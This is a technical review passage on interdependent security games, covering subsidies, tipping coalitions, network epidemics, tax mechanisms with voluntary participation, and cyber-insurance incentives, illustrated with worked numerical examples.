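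The *minimum critical coalition* is the smallest group of users whose protection leads everyone else to pay for protection. Here it is airline 3 alone. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, explain that a user's ability to tip others into paying depends on how much risk that user removes from them and how close they already are to paying. If the risk each user creates is the same for all the others, the coalition consists of the users who create the most risk. Otherwise, there is no simple rule for finding it.

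Kunreuther and Heal conclude that the smallest group that can tip the others is also the cheapest to pay, but their proof shows only that the cheapest group has no unnecessary members. A larger group can cost less. Suppose screening costs 75 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 195 for airline 3. The organizer could get all three to screen by paying 33 to airline 3 alone, or by paying 12 each to airlines 1 and 2, for a total of 24.

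### When the payment cannot stop

A temporary payment works only if the users who receive it want to stay protected once everyone else has joined. Airline 3 is on the borderline, because its cost and its eventual benefit are both 200. If its cost were 190, the organizer could pay it 28 to start and then stop paying. If its cost were 220, the organizer would need to pay 58 at first and then 20 for as long as it wanted airline 3 to keep screening. If the payment stopped, airline 3 would stop screening. Screening would then be worth only 70 to each of the remaining two airlines, even if the other continued, so both would stop too.

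Some users may prefer to stay unprotected whatever the others do. Heal and Kunreuther's general condition is that the organizer has to include any such users among those it pays or taxes.

The payments above are also based on the assumption that each airline expects to be the only one to change. If all of them expected the others to screen, they might need no payment. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could create that expectation by having its members refuse transferred bags from airlines that do not screen. Ordinary insurance is less promising, because an insurer covers its own client's losses whoever caused them and so has no reason to reward the client for making others safer. An insurer that covered every airline would have a reason to, since it would also pay for the other airlines' losses.

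### When protection replaces protection

Now suppose that protection also blocks whatever other people pass on, as a fully effective vaccine does. Kunreuther and Heal analyze a game in which two people can catch a disease either from the environment or from each other. With the same p, q and L as before, a vaccine is worth 280 to someone whose neighbour is unvaccinated but only 100 to someone whose neighbour is vaccinated. If the vaccine costs 150, exactly one of them gets vaccinated.

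If vaccination costs 300, neither person gets vaccinated, and their combined expected cost is 560. Vaccinating one of them would cut this to 400. The organizer could achieve this by paying one person slightly more than 20, but the other person would then have less reason to get vaccinated. If the vaccine wore off, the organizer would have to pay again each time.

Pooled effort creates a similar problem. *BRAID* (Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which each user's security depends on their own effort plus a weighted sum of their neighbours' efforts. Suppose two users each want a total of 3, and each benefits from half the other's effort. Both then choose an effort of 2. If an organizer pays one of them to raise their effort to 3, the other can cut theirs to 1.5 and still have a total of 3, so the subsidy saves the second user some effort but doesn't make them any safer.

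Equilibria are harder to calculate in large networks. Nowrouzi and colleagues trained a neural network that predicts them up to 43 times faster than the usual method, which updates each user's best response until nothing changes. The model also estimates how everyone's effort would respond if one user's costs changed, which would help compare subsidies.

Lelarge (2012) emphasizes in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that whether protection helps other people is a separate question from whether it encourages them to protect themselves. For example, a sign advertising a burglar alarm may send burglars to the neighbours, which makes the neighbours less safe but gives them more reason to buy an alarm.

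| What other people do | Effect on your safety | Your reason to do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the bags they check in | Safer | Stronger |
| Get a fully effective vaccine | Safer | Weaker |
| Advertise a burglar alarm | Less safe | Stronger |
| Serve more tasks on their phones | Less safe | Weaker |

How long a payment has to continue depends mostly on the last column. A temporary payment to a few users may be enough where choices reinforce each other. Where they replace each other, each person the organizer persuades makes the next harder to persuade, so the payment usually has to continue.

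### How the quality of protection matters

Bag screening and vaccination differ in how well they protect people from risks that come from others. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, connect the two cases in one model. Users form a large random network, and each decides whether to buy protection. An infection starts with a few users and spreads from neighbour to neighbour, and nobody can catch it twice.

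In one example, users have ten neighbours on average. An unprotected user has a 1% chance of direct infection from outside the network and a 50% chance of catching the infection from each infected neighbour. Protection removes the direct risk and lowers the chance of catching it from each infected neighbour to s, so a smaller s means better protection.

If a share h of users end up infected, a protected user escapes with probability e^(−10sh) and an unprotected one with probability 0.99e^(−5h). When a share γ of users buy protection, h must therefore satisfy

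1 − h = γe^(−10sh) + (1 − γ) × 0.99e^(−5h).

The benefit of protection is the difference between the two chances of escape, multiplied by the loss from an infection. The percentages in the table, calculated from Lelarge and Bolot's equations, give this benefit as a share of the loss.

| Share of users protected | Perfect protection (s = 0) | Leaky protection (s = 0.1) | Direct risk only (s = 0.5) |
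|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 36% | 0.007% |
| 50% | 89% | 45% | 0.007% |
| 90% | 2% | 53% | 0.007% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Perfect protection behaves like the vaccine. It becomes less valuable as more people buy it, so there is only one equilibrium.

The value of leaky protection first rises and then falls as more users buy it, a pattern that Lelarge also describes. When nobody else has it, infection is so common that a user who buys protection still has a 63% chance of being infected. As more users buy it, each has fewer infected neighbours, so the protection works more often. Eventually infection becomes so rare that unprotected users are fairly safe too.

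Suppose protection costs 45% of the loss. With the leaky version, adoption is stable at either zero or about 96% of users. The organizer has to get adoption past about 51%, after which it grows without further payment. With the perfect version, adoption settles at about 74% from any starting point.

Better protection can therefore lead to lower adoption, as Lelarge and Bolot point out. They explain that users of a weak technology have to pool their efforts, while a better one lets some of them free-ride. In this example, the network is still more secure with the perfect version, despite lower adoption. About 12% of users become infected, compared with 20% at the better equilibrium with the leaky version. Each user's total expected cost, including any protection, is 45% of the loss instead of 63%.

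Even when protection works perfectly, too few people buy it. Total costs would be lowest if about 82% of users bought it. To keep adoption at that level, the organizer would have to cover most of the price with a lasting subsidy equal to about 38% of the loss. Lelarge proves more generally that when users differ in how much they stand to lose, a planner would choose more protection than they do at any given price. This holds whether one user's protection gives others more or less reason to protect themselves.

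The case in the last column of the table resembles bag screening, because protection removes only the direct risk. If protection costs between 0.007% and 1% of the loss, everyone buying it and nobody buying it are both equilibria. The price of anarchy is at least 99, because almost every user becomes infected when nobody buys protection and none does when everyone buys it.

But paying a few users to protect themselves would achieve almost nothing. Even with 90% of users protected, the other 10% are enough to start an outbreak that reaches nearly everyone, and protection is still worth only 0.007% of the loss. The organizer would have to get nearly all users protected before it could stop paying. The existence of two equilibria does not by itself show that protecting a small group would lead the rest to protect themselves.

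### Protection against a lasting infection

In these games, a second infection or a second bomb does no further harm, but in an SIS model, infection can return after each recovery, so losses accumulate. This changes how users respond, even when protection is leaky.

*Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption* (2025) models two strains of a virus, one of which spreads more easily. Infected people can switch from one strain to the other through mutation. Protection multiplies a healthy person's chance of catching either strain by a factor α between 0 and 1. People buy it if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents at that moment. This benefit is proportional to the rate of infection, so it shrinks as others protect themselves.

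The paper proves that greater adoption lowers the long-run level of both strains, provided the infection spreads easily enough compared with recovery and mutation. There is then a unique equilibrium, in which everyone buys protection if it is cheap, nobody does if it is expensive, and some people do at prices in between.

If mutation only turns the weaker strain into the stronger one, the weaker strain cannot survive. The level of infection then follows directly from the price of protection. At an equilibrium where some people buy it and others do not, its cost C must equal its benefit:

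C = (1 − α) × β × (loss per infection) × θ.

A subsidy that makes protection 5% cheaper therefore lowers the infected share θ by 5%. If the subsidy ends, θ returns to its old level.

The range of prices over which a subsidy changes behavior can be narrow. With the paper's values for the stronger strain, protection cuts the chance of infection by 35%, and each infection costs 100. Everyone buys protection if it costs less than about 17, and nobody does if it costs more than about 19. The infected share is 85% with no protection and still 76% when everyone has it. Once everyone buys protection, a larger subsidy has no effect, and only better protection would reduce infections further.

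The mix of strains also affects how much protection people buy. In the paper's simulations where the stronger strain could mutate into the weaker one but not the reverse, the stronger strain disappeared once the mutation rate exceeded 0.16. People then bought less protection because the weaker strain, though it had become more common, did less harm.

Satapathi and Hota (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics*, study people with different numbers of contacts. A healthy person with d contacts buys protection once the risk from each contact exceeds

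C / [(1 − α) × d × (loss per infection)].

Someone with ten contacts therefore acts when the risk per contact is a tenth of the level that would persuade someone with one. Satapathi and Hota prove that there is again a unique equilibrium in which the infection persists.

The people with the most contacts are thus the first to protect themselves and need the smallest subsidy. Airline 3, by contrast, needed the largest payment because much of the danger it created fell on its competitors. An organizer looking for influential users has to ask how much of their own risk those users already take into account.

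### Where the phones fit

When some phone owners cut back, infection falls and the others have less reason to be careful, so their caution replaces each other's.

In the running example with a reward of 4, each owner serves 2.29 tasks and 12.8% of phones are compromised. If the operator pays half the owners extra to serve only 1 task each, the other half increase their participation to 3.22 tasks, and 4.1% of phones remain compromised. If the other half stayed at 2.29, average participation would be below the limit of 2 and the infection would die out. When the extra payment ends, the infection returns to 12.8%. Cutting the reward to 2 for everyone would eliminate the infection and save the operator money.

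The operator could also subsidize security software. Suppose the software halves the chance that a task infects a phone, and owners keep their participation levels fixed. The service time it saves can be calculated from the phone model, and is greatest when an unprotected phone would be compromised about 59% of the time. If infection is less common than that, the software becomes less valuable as others install it. If infection is more common, an unprotected phone is reinfected so soon after each recovery that halving the risk saves little time, so each owner who installs the software makes it more valuable to the others.

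Owners who adapt to the risk are unlikely to reach that range, since the compromised fraction among them peaks at about 21%. Phones that always serve 4 tasks reach it, with 75% compromised at τ = 1. A temporary software subsidy is therefore most likely to start a lasting change where participation stays high despite the infection and owners still care enough about security to install the software.

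## When users can refuse the mechanism

The organizer in the previous section had its own money to spend, and users could not refuse to pay its taxes. Many organizers have neither advantage. For example, an industry group that wants its members to improve their security usually has to pay some members with money it collects from others, and any member can decline to take part.

Refusing is attractive because protection is *non-excludable*, meaning nobody can limit its benefits to the people who pay for it. A company that leaves the group stops paying, but its partners' systems remain well protected, so fewer attacks reach it through them.

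Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, study how users' ability to refuse limits mechanisms that work through taxes and rewards. The designer has three aims. Investments in protection should be *optimal*, meaning they minimize users' total expected losses and investment costs. *Budget balance* requires the mechanism to pay out no more than it collects. *Voluntary participation* requires each user to prefer joining to staying out when everyone else joins.

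To check whether users would participate voluntarily, the designer has to predict what would happen if one user left. The remaining users would choose the investments that are best for them as a group given what the leaver invests, and the leaver would choose what is best for itself given their investments. Naghizadeh and Liu call this outcome an *exit equilibrium*.

### A provider and its clients

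Suppose a software provider serves four client companies. An attacker who breaks into the provider can reach every client, while one who breaks into a client can reach the provider but not the other clients. These connections form a *star*, with the provider at the centre and the clients as leaves.

A company with x units of protection expects to lose $1,000 × exp(−x). A client's protection is its own investment plus the provider's, and the provider's protection is the sum of all five investments. Each unit costs $200.

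Without a mechanism, the provider invests 1.61 units, the point at which a little more protection would save it exactly what it cost. The clients invest nothing, because with the provider's investment in place, a little more protection would also save them only what it cost. The best plan for all five together is for the provider to invest 3.22 units, since its protection helps everybody.

| | Provider's cost | Each client's cost | Total for all five |
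|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | $522 | $200 | $1,322 |
| Optimal investment, before taxes | $684 | $40 | $844 |

The optimal plan saves each client $160 compared with having no mechanism, so a client would pay up to $160 in tax if those were the only two options. But if only one client leaves, the mechanism continues without it. The provider and the other three clients still gain from joint protection, so the provider invests 3.00 units and the client that left expects to lose only $50. Staying would save that client only $10, so it will pay at most $10 in tax.

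Individual rationality, Naghizadeh and Liu's term for being better off than with no mechanism, is therefore a much weaker test here than voluntary participation. The group could threaten to disband if a client left, but it would have no reason to follow through, because disbanding would raise the other four clients' combined cost from $799 to $1,122.

### Two tax rules

The *Pivotal mechanism* charges each user for the effect of their presence on everyone else. Let gⱼ be user j's expected loss plus investment cost, x* the optimal investments, and x̂ⁱ the exit equilibrium after user i leaves. User i's tax is

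tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ(x*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ(x̂ⁱ).

A negative tax is a reward. The first sum plus the user's own cost is the group's total cost, so users who want to lower their own cost, including the tax, also want to lower the group's. The tax therefore secures optimal investment. It also secures voluntary participation. User i's cost, including the tax, is the group's total cost at the optimum minus the others' total cost if i left. Since the optimum has the lowest possible total cost, this difference cannot exceed i's cost after leaving.

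However, these taxes need not add up to zero. If the provider left, the clients' combined costs would rise by $640, so the provider receives $640. Each client's presence raises the others' costs by about $5 because it leads the provider to invest more. The designer collects $19 in total from the four clients and so has a deficit of $621.

The rule also requires the designer to know each user's costs. In the usual Pivotal mechanism, the designer can learn these by asking, because a user's answer does not affect the amount subtracted. Under this rule it does, because how a user behaves after leaving depends on that user's own costs.

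The *Externality mechanism* balances the budget instead. Each user pays for every unit of investment in the network, including their own, at a price equal to what the last unit saves them. The mechanism then reimburses users for the cost of their own investments. With bᵢⱼ for what one more unit of investment by user j would save user i, and cᵢ for user i's cost per unit, the tax is

tᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ* − cᵢxᵢ*.

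At the optimum, the last unit of investment saves all users together exactly what it costs, so the payments cover the reimbursements. In the example, the last unit saves each company $40, so each pays 3.22 × $40, or $129, and the provider gets back the $644 it spent.

The designer can find these prices without knowing the users' costs. Each user proposes investments and prices for everyone. The designer averages the proposed investments, sets each user's prices from two other users' messages, and penalizes disagreement between proposals. In equilibrium, every user would choose the same set of investments for the group, given their own prices. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* uses the same process but assumes that users have an outside reason to join, such as a government requirement or a product discount.

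| | Provider's cost after tax | Each client's cost after tax | Designer's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal mechanism | $44 | $45 | −$621 |
| Externality mechanism | $169 | $169 | $0 |
| Cost to a company that leaves alone | $522 | $50 | |

Under the Externality mechanism, all five companies do better than with no mechanism. A client could still cut its cost from $169 to $50 by leaving, so voluntary participation fails.

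### Why no tax rule always works

Naghizadeh and Liu prove that no tax-based mechanism, including these two rules, can guarantee optimal investment, budget balance and voluntary participation together in every network. The star network is a counterexample, and one is enough to prove the result.

The proof considers a star network with N users. An unprotected user has an expected loss of 1, x units of protection reduce that loss to exp(−x), and each unit costs c < 1. The proof adds up the most that each user would pay to stay in the mechanism.

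At the optimum only the centre invests. It invests x = ln(N/c), where N × exp(−x) = c, so each user expects to lose c/N.

If a leaf leaves, the centre invests for the benefit of the remaining N − 1 users, and the leaf that left expects to lose c/(N − 1). A leaf would therefore pay at most c/(N − 1) − c/N to stay, and all N − 1 leaves together would pay at most c/N.

If the centre leaves, it invests only for itself and stops at ln(1/c), where its expected loss is c. Its total cost is then c + c ln(1/c), compared with c/N + c ln(N/c) if it stays. The most it would pay to stay is the difference, c − c/N − c ln N, which is negative for every star with at least three users, so the centre needs a reward to stay.

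Adding the two limits gives the most that any set of taxes can raise:

c/N + (c − c/N − c ln N) = c(1 − ln N).

This is negative when N is 3 or more, because ln 3 is about 1.10. In the example with five companies and c = 0.2, the best possible tax rule still runs a deficit of $122.

Three users is a borderline case. When a leaf leaves, the other two do equally well whichever of them invests, so other exit equilibria exist, some of them worse for the leaver. This tie disappears when N ≥ 4.

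The centre's departure has a second exit equilibrium at any of these sizes. Each leaf may expect the centre to invest nothing and so invest ln(1/c) itself. The centre then free-rides on all of them and loses only c^(N−1). This makes leaving more attractive to the centre, and the most the taxes can raise falls to

c^(N−1) − c ln(N/c).

The deficit in the example grows from $122 to $642, so the impossibility holds whichever of the two equilibria the centre expects.

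A sponsor might still find the deficit worth covering. In the first equilibrium, the deficit grows only with the logarithm of N, while the total saving from optimal investment, c(N − 1 − ln N), grows almost in proportion to N. With five companies, a $122 contribution would make possible a saving of $478. With 50 companies, it would take $582 to save about $9,000.

The companies could also settle for less than the optimum. Suppose the provider signs an agreement with only one client and invests 2.30 units, the best level for the two of them. The provider needs a payment of at least $39, and the client would pay up to $100, because either one's departure would end the agreement. The other three clients free-ride, but total costs still fall from $1,322 to $961, a drop that is about three quarters of the possible saving. The clients would have to agree on which of them pays, since each would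 prefer that another client paid.

### Networks where all three aims are possible

The theorem rules out a tax rule that works for every network, but a designer who knows the network may still find one that works for it.

Naghizadeh and Liu's other counterexample is a network in which an attacker gets in through the least protected user. Its risk function approximates this *weakest link*, and a number ρ sets how closely. When one user leaves, everyone's expected loss doubles, including the leaver's own. The leaver saves on investment, and this saving grows with the number of users. No tax rule can meet all three aims once

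N > 2(e/2)^ρ,

where e is about 2.718. With ρ = 1, three users are enough to cause the problem. With ρ = 5 it takes 10, and with ρ = 10 it takes 44. In smaller networks the Externality mechanism meets all three aims, though the Pivotal mechanism still runs a deficit. The more closely the model resembles a true weakest link, the larger the network can be before leaving pays, because someone who cuts back becomes the weak link and suffers for it.

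The aims can also be compatible when users depend mainly on each other. Suppose three companies each benefit twice as much from a unit of another's investment as from a unit of their own, and a unit costs $50. Under the optimal plan, each company's total cost is $98. Their situations are identical, so the taxes in the Externality mechanism are zero.

If one company leaves, the other two may continue to invest. The leaver then invests nothing and expects to lose only $11. In another exit equilibrium, the other two invest nothing and the leaver has to invest alone, at a total cost of $330. If the companies expect the second outcome, they all prefer to stay, and the Pivotal mechanism runs a surplus.

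Naghizadeh and Liu count such cases as successes. But both equilibria exist at the same costs, so success depends on which one users expect. The two users who stay have good reason to prefer the second, which costs them $10 each instead of $147. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that in a repeated game, users could punish anyone who leaves by switching to the equilibrium that is worse for the leaver.

If a user's own investment protects it more than anyone else's does, neither rule meets all three aims in this model. Both rules come closer to meeting them when users depend less on one another, but users then have less to gain from a mechanism. The rules also fail in a network where everyone relies heavily on a single user, for much the same reason as in the star.

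Differences between users can help the mechanism avoid a deficit. In one simulation, eight of ten users relied mostly on their own investments, and the other two relied almost entirely on other people's. The Pivotal mechanism ran a surplus because the two reliant users paid enough to reward the eight who invested. When the reliant users could protect themselves nearly as well as others could protect them, they free-rode after leaving the mechanism, and the surplus turned into a deficit.

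### When leaving means losing the service

In the phone model, a phone that serves no tasks cannot catch the infection. An owner who opts out therefore has a utility of zero whatever the other owners do, and gains nothing from their caution.

Suppose the operator in the running example pays a reward of 4 per task and lets owners choose between serving exactly 2 tasks and serving none. Every owner chooses to serve, the infection dies out, and each owner has a utility of 1.83. The operator could then deduct a membership fee of up to 7 from each owner's reward of 8 before anyone preferred to leave, because the remaining payment of 1 is worth just enough to cover the cost of the work. With a fee of 7, the operator would earn 15 per phone, compared with 12 from the best reward per task.

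This works because the operator can exclude owners who reject the limit. Each owner would still gain by being the only one to serve 4 tasks, but the operator pays the rewards and can refuse to make an exception. If the infection could also reach phones through, for example, a household's Wi-Fi, leaving would no longer remove the risk, and owners who left would benefit from other people's caution.

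Naghizadeh and Liu note that tax mechanisms can meet all three aims for excludable goods such as transmission power in a wireless network. Exclusion does not solve every problem when the mechanism cannot use money. In *Collective Upkeep*, Madsen and Shmaya (2024) study groups that rely on their members' effort, such as users whose contributions improve a recommendation engine. Total welfare is highest when the members with the lowest costs of effort do the work, but some members would then leave or misstate their costs. To keep them, the best mechanism moves work from members with intermediate costs to some with high costs, and uses up to two membership tiers that give more access to those who contribute more.

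### Insurance as a contract users can decline

Cyber-insurance covers losses from attacks. Insurers can offer discounts to users who protect themselves, but users are usually free to decline the policy. Insurers also face *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured users to take less care because someone else bears the loss. According to the survey *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), most papers find that insurance adds no incentive for protection, and users may buy it instead of protecting themselves.

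Bolot and Lelarge (2008) are more optimistic in *Cyber Insurance as an Incentive for Internet Security*. They argue that insurance strongly encourages protection if premiums penalize users who do not invest, and that it can tip a whole network into investing. The users in their model are risk-averse, so they would pay a *risk premium* on top of their expected loss to be free of the risk.

The airlines from the previous section show how a user's right to refuse limits the penalty. When neither airline screens its bags, airline 1 would raise its expected cost from 280 to 295 by starting to screen. Suppose an insurer offers full cover at a premium equal to the expected loss, plus a surcharge for airlines that do not screen. A surcharge above 15 makes screening cheaper for an insured airline. But airline 1 could go without both insurance and screening, at a cost of 280 plus its risk premium.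 Unless that risk premium is above 15, it will refuse the policy instead of screening.

Compulsory insurance prevents users from opting out. Bolot and Lelarge describe a model by Hofmann in which a compulsory insurance monopoly leads to more investment than competing insurers do.

The insurer must also be able to observe protection. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) points out that Lelarge and Bolot's results hold when there is no moral hazard, and that Lelarge and Bolot do not explain how to deal with it in practice. In *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies*, Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu (2018) study one solution, which is to inspect the client's security before the contract begins. A profit-maximizing insurer offers a base premium, a discount proportional to the inspection score, and cover for a share of the losses. Clients can refuse the contract.

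With a single client, insurance never increases effort, even if the inspection is perfectly accurate. In the paper's numerical example, the client exerts 1.24 units of effort with insurance and a perfect inspection, compared with 1.63 without insurance. An uninsured client exerts some of its effort to reduce uncertainty. Full insurance removes that uncertainty, so the extra effort is no longer worthwhile.

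The result can reverse when clients affect each other. If half of each client's effort also protects one other client, effort without insurance in the same example is only 1.08, because each client relies on the other. With a perfect inspection, the insurer sets discounts that raise effort to 1.16. The insurer pays for both clients' losses, so it gains when each protects the other.

Effort rises only if this gain outweighs the effort that insurance makes unnecessary. With these values, more than 38% of one client's effort must carry over to the other. In a group of ten identical clients, it is enough for about 4% to carry over to each of the others. If the insurer cannot observe effort at all, insurance always lowers it, and insurance with a noisy inspection can lower it too.

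Kunreuther and Muermann (2007), in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies*, show why observing protection is not enough. Their insurer sees exactly what each client does and charges a fair premium, but the discount reflects only the reduction in that client's own expected loss. Suppose two clients can each lose $1,000, any loss spreads to the other, and each has a chance p of causing a loss. A client who slightly reduces its own chance earns a discount at a rate of (1 − p) × $1,000, but the two clients' combined expected losses fall by twice as much.

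For instance, if the initial chance is 20% and a reduction of d costs $7,500 × d², each client lowers the chance to 14%, but both would be better off if they lowered it to 8%. Kunreuther and Muermann propose two partial remedies. A deductible makes the client bear part of each loss, which gives them another reason to prevent it. "At-fault" insurance makes clients liable for the losses they pass on, so their premiums reflect those losses too.

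An insurer's aversion to risk can also help. In the model of Khalili and colleagues, a more risk-averse insurer is more likely to raise its clients' effort, and it encourages more effort when losses tend to hit many clients together. *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022) proves that insurance can lead users to protect themselves better if the insurer is more risk-averse than the user and its assessment of the risk responds more strongly to what the user does.

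### Clients who join but wish there were no insurer

Khalili and colleagues also consider two clients who are not risk-averse. Such clients gain nothing from ordinary insurance, but the insurer can still profit by getting each to protect the other. Both clients then exert the socially optimal effort, and neither wants to opt out alone. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which applies only to larger networks.

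Suppose each of two clients expects to lose $1,000 × exp(−x), where x is its own effort plus half of the other's, and each unit of effort costs $200. The figures below come from applying the paper's model to this case.

| Situation | Cost per client |
|---|---|
| No insurer | $415 |
| Both insured, before payments to the insurer | $402 |
| One client refuses while the other is insured | $453 for the client that refuses |

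If one client refuses, the insurer's most profitable contract with the other covers a quarter of that client's losses and offers no discount. The insured client then cuts its effort from 1.07 units to 0.69, and the client that refused has to raise its own from 1.07 to 1.26. To avoid that outcome, each client will pay the insurer up to $51 more than it expects to get back.

The insurer earns $102, although better protection saves only $25 in total. The clients pay the difference, and each ends up $38 worse off than with no insurer. They still want to stay, because the insurer has made it even worse to be the only one who refuses. In the star, clients wanted to leave even though the mechanism made them better off. Voluntary participation is the weaker test in this case, so a regulator could not conclude that users had benefited just because they all signed up willingly.

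### Clients who leave later

A client can also accept a policy and leave when the price changes. Under a *bonus-malus* system, the premium rises after a claim and falls after a period without one. In *A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (2021), clients can decline such a policy at the start or withdraw after a claim raises their premium. The penalty for a loss therefore cannot exceed what the client would accept to stay insured.

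Past claims are also a poor guide to effort when losses are rare, since most careless clients will not have made any. Khalili, Zhang and Liu, in *Effective Premium Discrimination for Designing Cyber Insurance Policies with Rare Losses*, find that adjusting premiums after the fact does not raise effort in this case. Inspecting clients beforehand still can, provided the clients believe losses are even rarer than the insurer does.

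## Users who learn slowly or choose imperfectly

Most of the users described so far either take a fixed action or work out the best one from accurate knowledge of the risk. Real users may hear about an infection late and misjudge it when they do. These delays and errors can make a network safer or more dangerous, depending on whether they make people more or less cautious.

### Switching protection on and off

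*Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation* (Theodorakopoulos, Le Boudec and Baras, 2010) models users who can repeatedly change their minds about protection. At any time, each user is susceptible, infected or protected. Users meet at random, and a susceptible user who meets an infected one catches the infection. Protected users are immune.

In this model, β is the rate of meetings that could pass on the infection, so it corresponds to βa in the phone model. Infected users recover at rate δ. The model also adds a *learning rate* γ, which is how often a user finds out what share I of the network is infected and reconsiders their protection.

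Protection costs c_P and infection costs c_I. A user who receives an update compares c_P with I × c_I, the expected cost of going unprotected at the current infection level I, and chooses the lower. Users therefore protect themselves when I is above c_P/c_I and drop their protection when it is below. They do not plan ahead. After an infection, a user starts out protected, as might happen if the technician who cleaned an infected phone also installed security software.

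If β is greater than δ, the infection persists, and the infected share settles at the smaller of

c_P/c_I and (1 − δ/β) / (1 + δ/γ).

The second expression comes from two balances. The infection level stays steady only if each infected user infects exactly one other before recovering, which requires a susceptible share of δ/β. The remaining 1 − δ/β of users are either infected, with share I, or protected, with share P. While I is below c_P/c_I, nobody chooses to switch protection on, so users enter the protected group only by recovering, at rate δI. They leave it when they learn from an update that the danger is low, at rate γP. Setting these two flows equal gives P = (δ/γ)I, and substituting this into I + P = 1 − δ/β gives the formula.

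The table uses β = 2, δ = 1 and c_P/c_I = 0.3.

| Learning rate γ | Susceptible | Infected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 9 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Faster learning raises infection because protected users learn sooner that they can do without protection, and are then exposed again. At γ = 9, the second expression alone would give 45%. But once more than 30% of users are infected, updates lead people to protect themselves, so infection stops rising at 30%.

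The extra infection also makes users worse off on average. Half of them are susceptible at every learning rate in the table, so faster learning only moves users from the protected group to the infected group, and infection costs more than protection. If infection costs 100 per unit of time and protection costs 30, the average cost per user rises from 22 at γ = 0.25 to 32.5 at γ = 1 and 36 at γ = 9. Yet at γ = 1 a user who drops protection expects to save 5, because they ignore the infections they may pass on.

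Theodorakopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern when users switched gradually around the threshold instead of all at once. They also ran simulations using records of Bluetooth contacts among 41 devices that people carried at a conference for about three days. Infections lasted six hours on average, and users received updates every hour, every six hours or once a day. More frequent updates led to more infection. Because the contacts were real but the users' responses were programmed, these simulations support the model's assumptions about who meets whom, but not those about how people decide.

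In some of the simulations, one group of users protected themselves once 10% of the network was infected, and the other waited until 90% was. The cautious group spent most of its time protected. The other group had about as much infection as it would have had alone and accounted for most of the increase in infection when updates became more frequent.

### Why recovery matters so much

The effect of the learning rate depends on what happens to users after they recover. If they returned to the network unprotected, nobody would enter the protected group while infection was below 30%. The group would empty, and infection would climb towards 50% until it passed 30% and people started to protect themselves. Infection would settle at 30% whatever the learning rate, so slow learning would no longer help.

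*Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics* (Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues, 2022) studies a model in which recovery gives no immunity. Healthy people copy the choices of other healthy people who are doing better, and protection reduces but does not eliminate their chance of infection. The speed of copying does not appear in the formulas for the long-run infection level. In one numerical example, infection swings widely before settling at 16.7%, with 60% of healthy people unprotected. The speed does affect the path to that level, and Satapathi and colleagues warn that ignoring it could lead to counterproductive control measures.

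The phone model gives a similar result. A recovered phone is as vulnerable as before, so owners who revise their participation slowly still reach the same resting point, if they reach one at all.

If cleaned phones did come back with software that made them immune, the operator would have a financial interest in how long owners kept the software. Suppose each owner always serves 4 tasks, so βa = 2 in the running example, as in the table. Protected phones keep working, so effective participation is 3.6 tasks at γ = 0.25, 3 at γ = 1 and 2.8 at γ = 9. The basic model's cap of 2 limits only the work of unprotected phones.

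### When a protection subsidy works

A subsidy lowers c_P and therefore the infection level at which people protect themselves. It reduces long-run infection only if that level is what limits infection.

With the same costs of 100 and 30, fast learners (γ = 9) respond to any subsidy. Paying 10 towards the cost of protection lowers infection from 30% to 20%. With γ = 1, infection is already at 25% without a subsidy, so only the part of a subsidy above 5 reduces it. A quarter of all users would collect the first 5 for protection that they have anyway because they recently recovered. A subsidy of 10 again lowers infection to 20%.

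The organizer may do better by making protection last. When infection is below c_P/c_I, learning affects it only by leading people to drop protection. The organizer could therefore send prompt warnings to unprotected users while supplying recovered users with software on a fixed contract. If the software lasted four recovery times on average, infection would settle at 10%. A subsidy of 20 would achieve the same result among fast learners, but the organizer would have to keep paying it to the 40% of users who would then be protected.

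Users would still have to accept the contract. At 10% infection, protection costs them 30 and saves them only 10, so many would prefer to cancel.

### Picking the worse option some of the time

Users may also know the infection level and still choose badly. Maitra and colleagues describe this with the *logit choice rule*, under which people usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one, and do so less often the more it would cost them. If following distancing advice has payoff U_F and ignoring it has payoff U_I, the share of people who choose to follow is

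e^(σU_F) / (e^(σU_F) + e^(σU_I)).

σ measures how precisely people choose. At σ = 0 they pick at random, so half of them follow the advice. When σ is large, almost everyone picks the option with the higher payoff.

In this model, people who follow the advice do not spread the disease. If a share x follow it, the transmission rate falls from β to β(1 − x), and a small outbreak dies out if x exceeds 1 − δ/β. When there is no infection, however, following the advice is a nuisance with no benefit, so precise choosers ignore it and leave the population open to an outbreak. Imprecise choosers keep following it by mistake, and if they make enough of these mistakes, the disease cannot return.

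In the main example, β = 0.75 and δ = 0.45, so at least 40% of people must follow the advice. With 40% following and no infection, ignoring the advice is worth 0.24 more than following it. Under the logit rule, the ratio of people who ignore the advice to people who follow it is then e^(0.24σ). This ratio must be no higher than 60 to 40, or 1.5, so σ can be at most ln(1.5)/0.24 = 1.69.

| Precision σ | Share following the advice | Share infected in the long run |
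|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.69 | 40% | 0% |
| 2.95 | 35% | 8% |
| 7.09 | 25% | 20% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | about 40% |

The general result (Theorem 1) applies when the basic reproduction number β/δ is between 1 and 2 and, without infection, the advantage of ignoring the advice is at least as large when other people follow it as when they don't. The infection-free state is then stable below a threshold value of σ and unstable above it. The upper limit is 2 because even people who choose at random follow the advice only half the time, which at best halves transmission.

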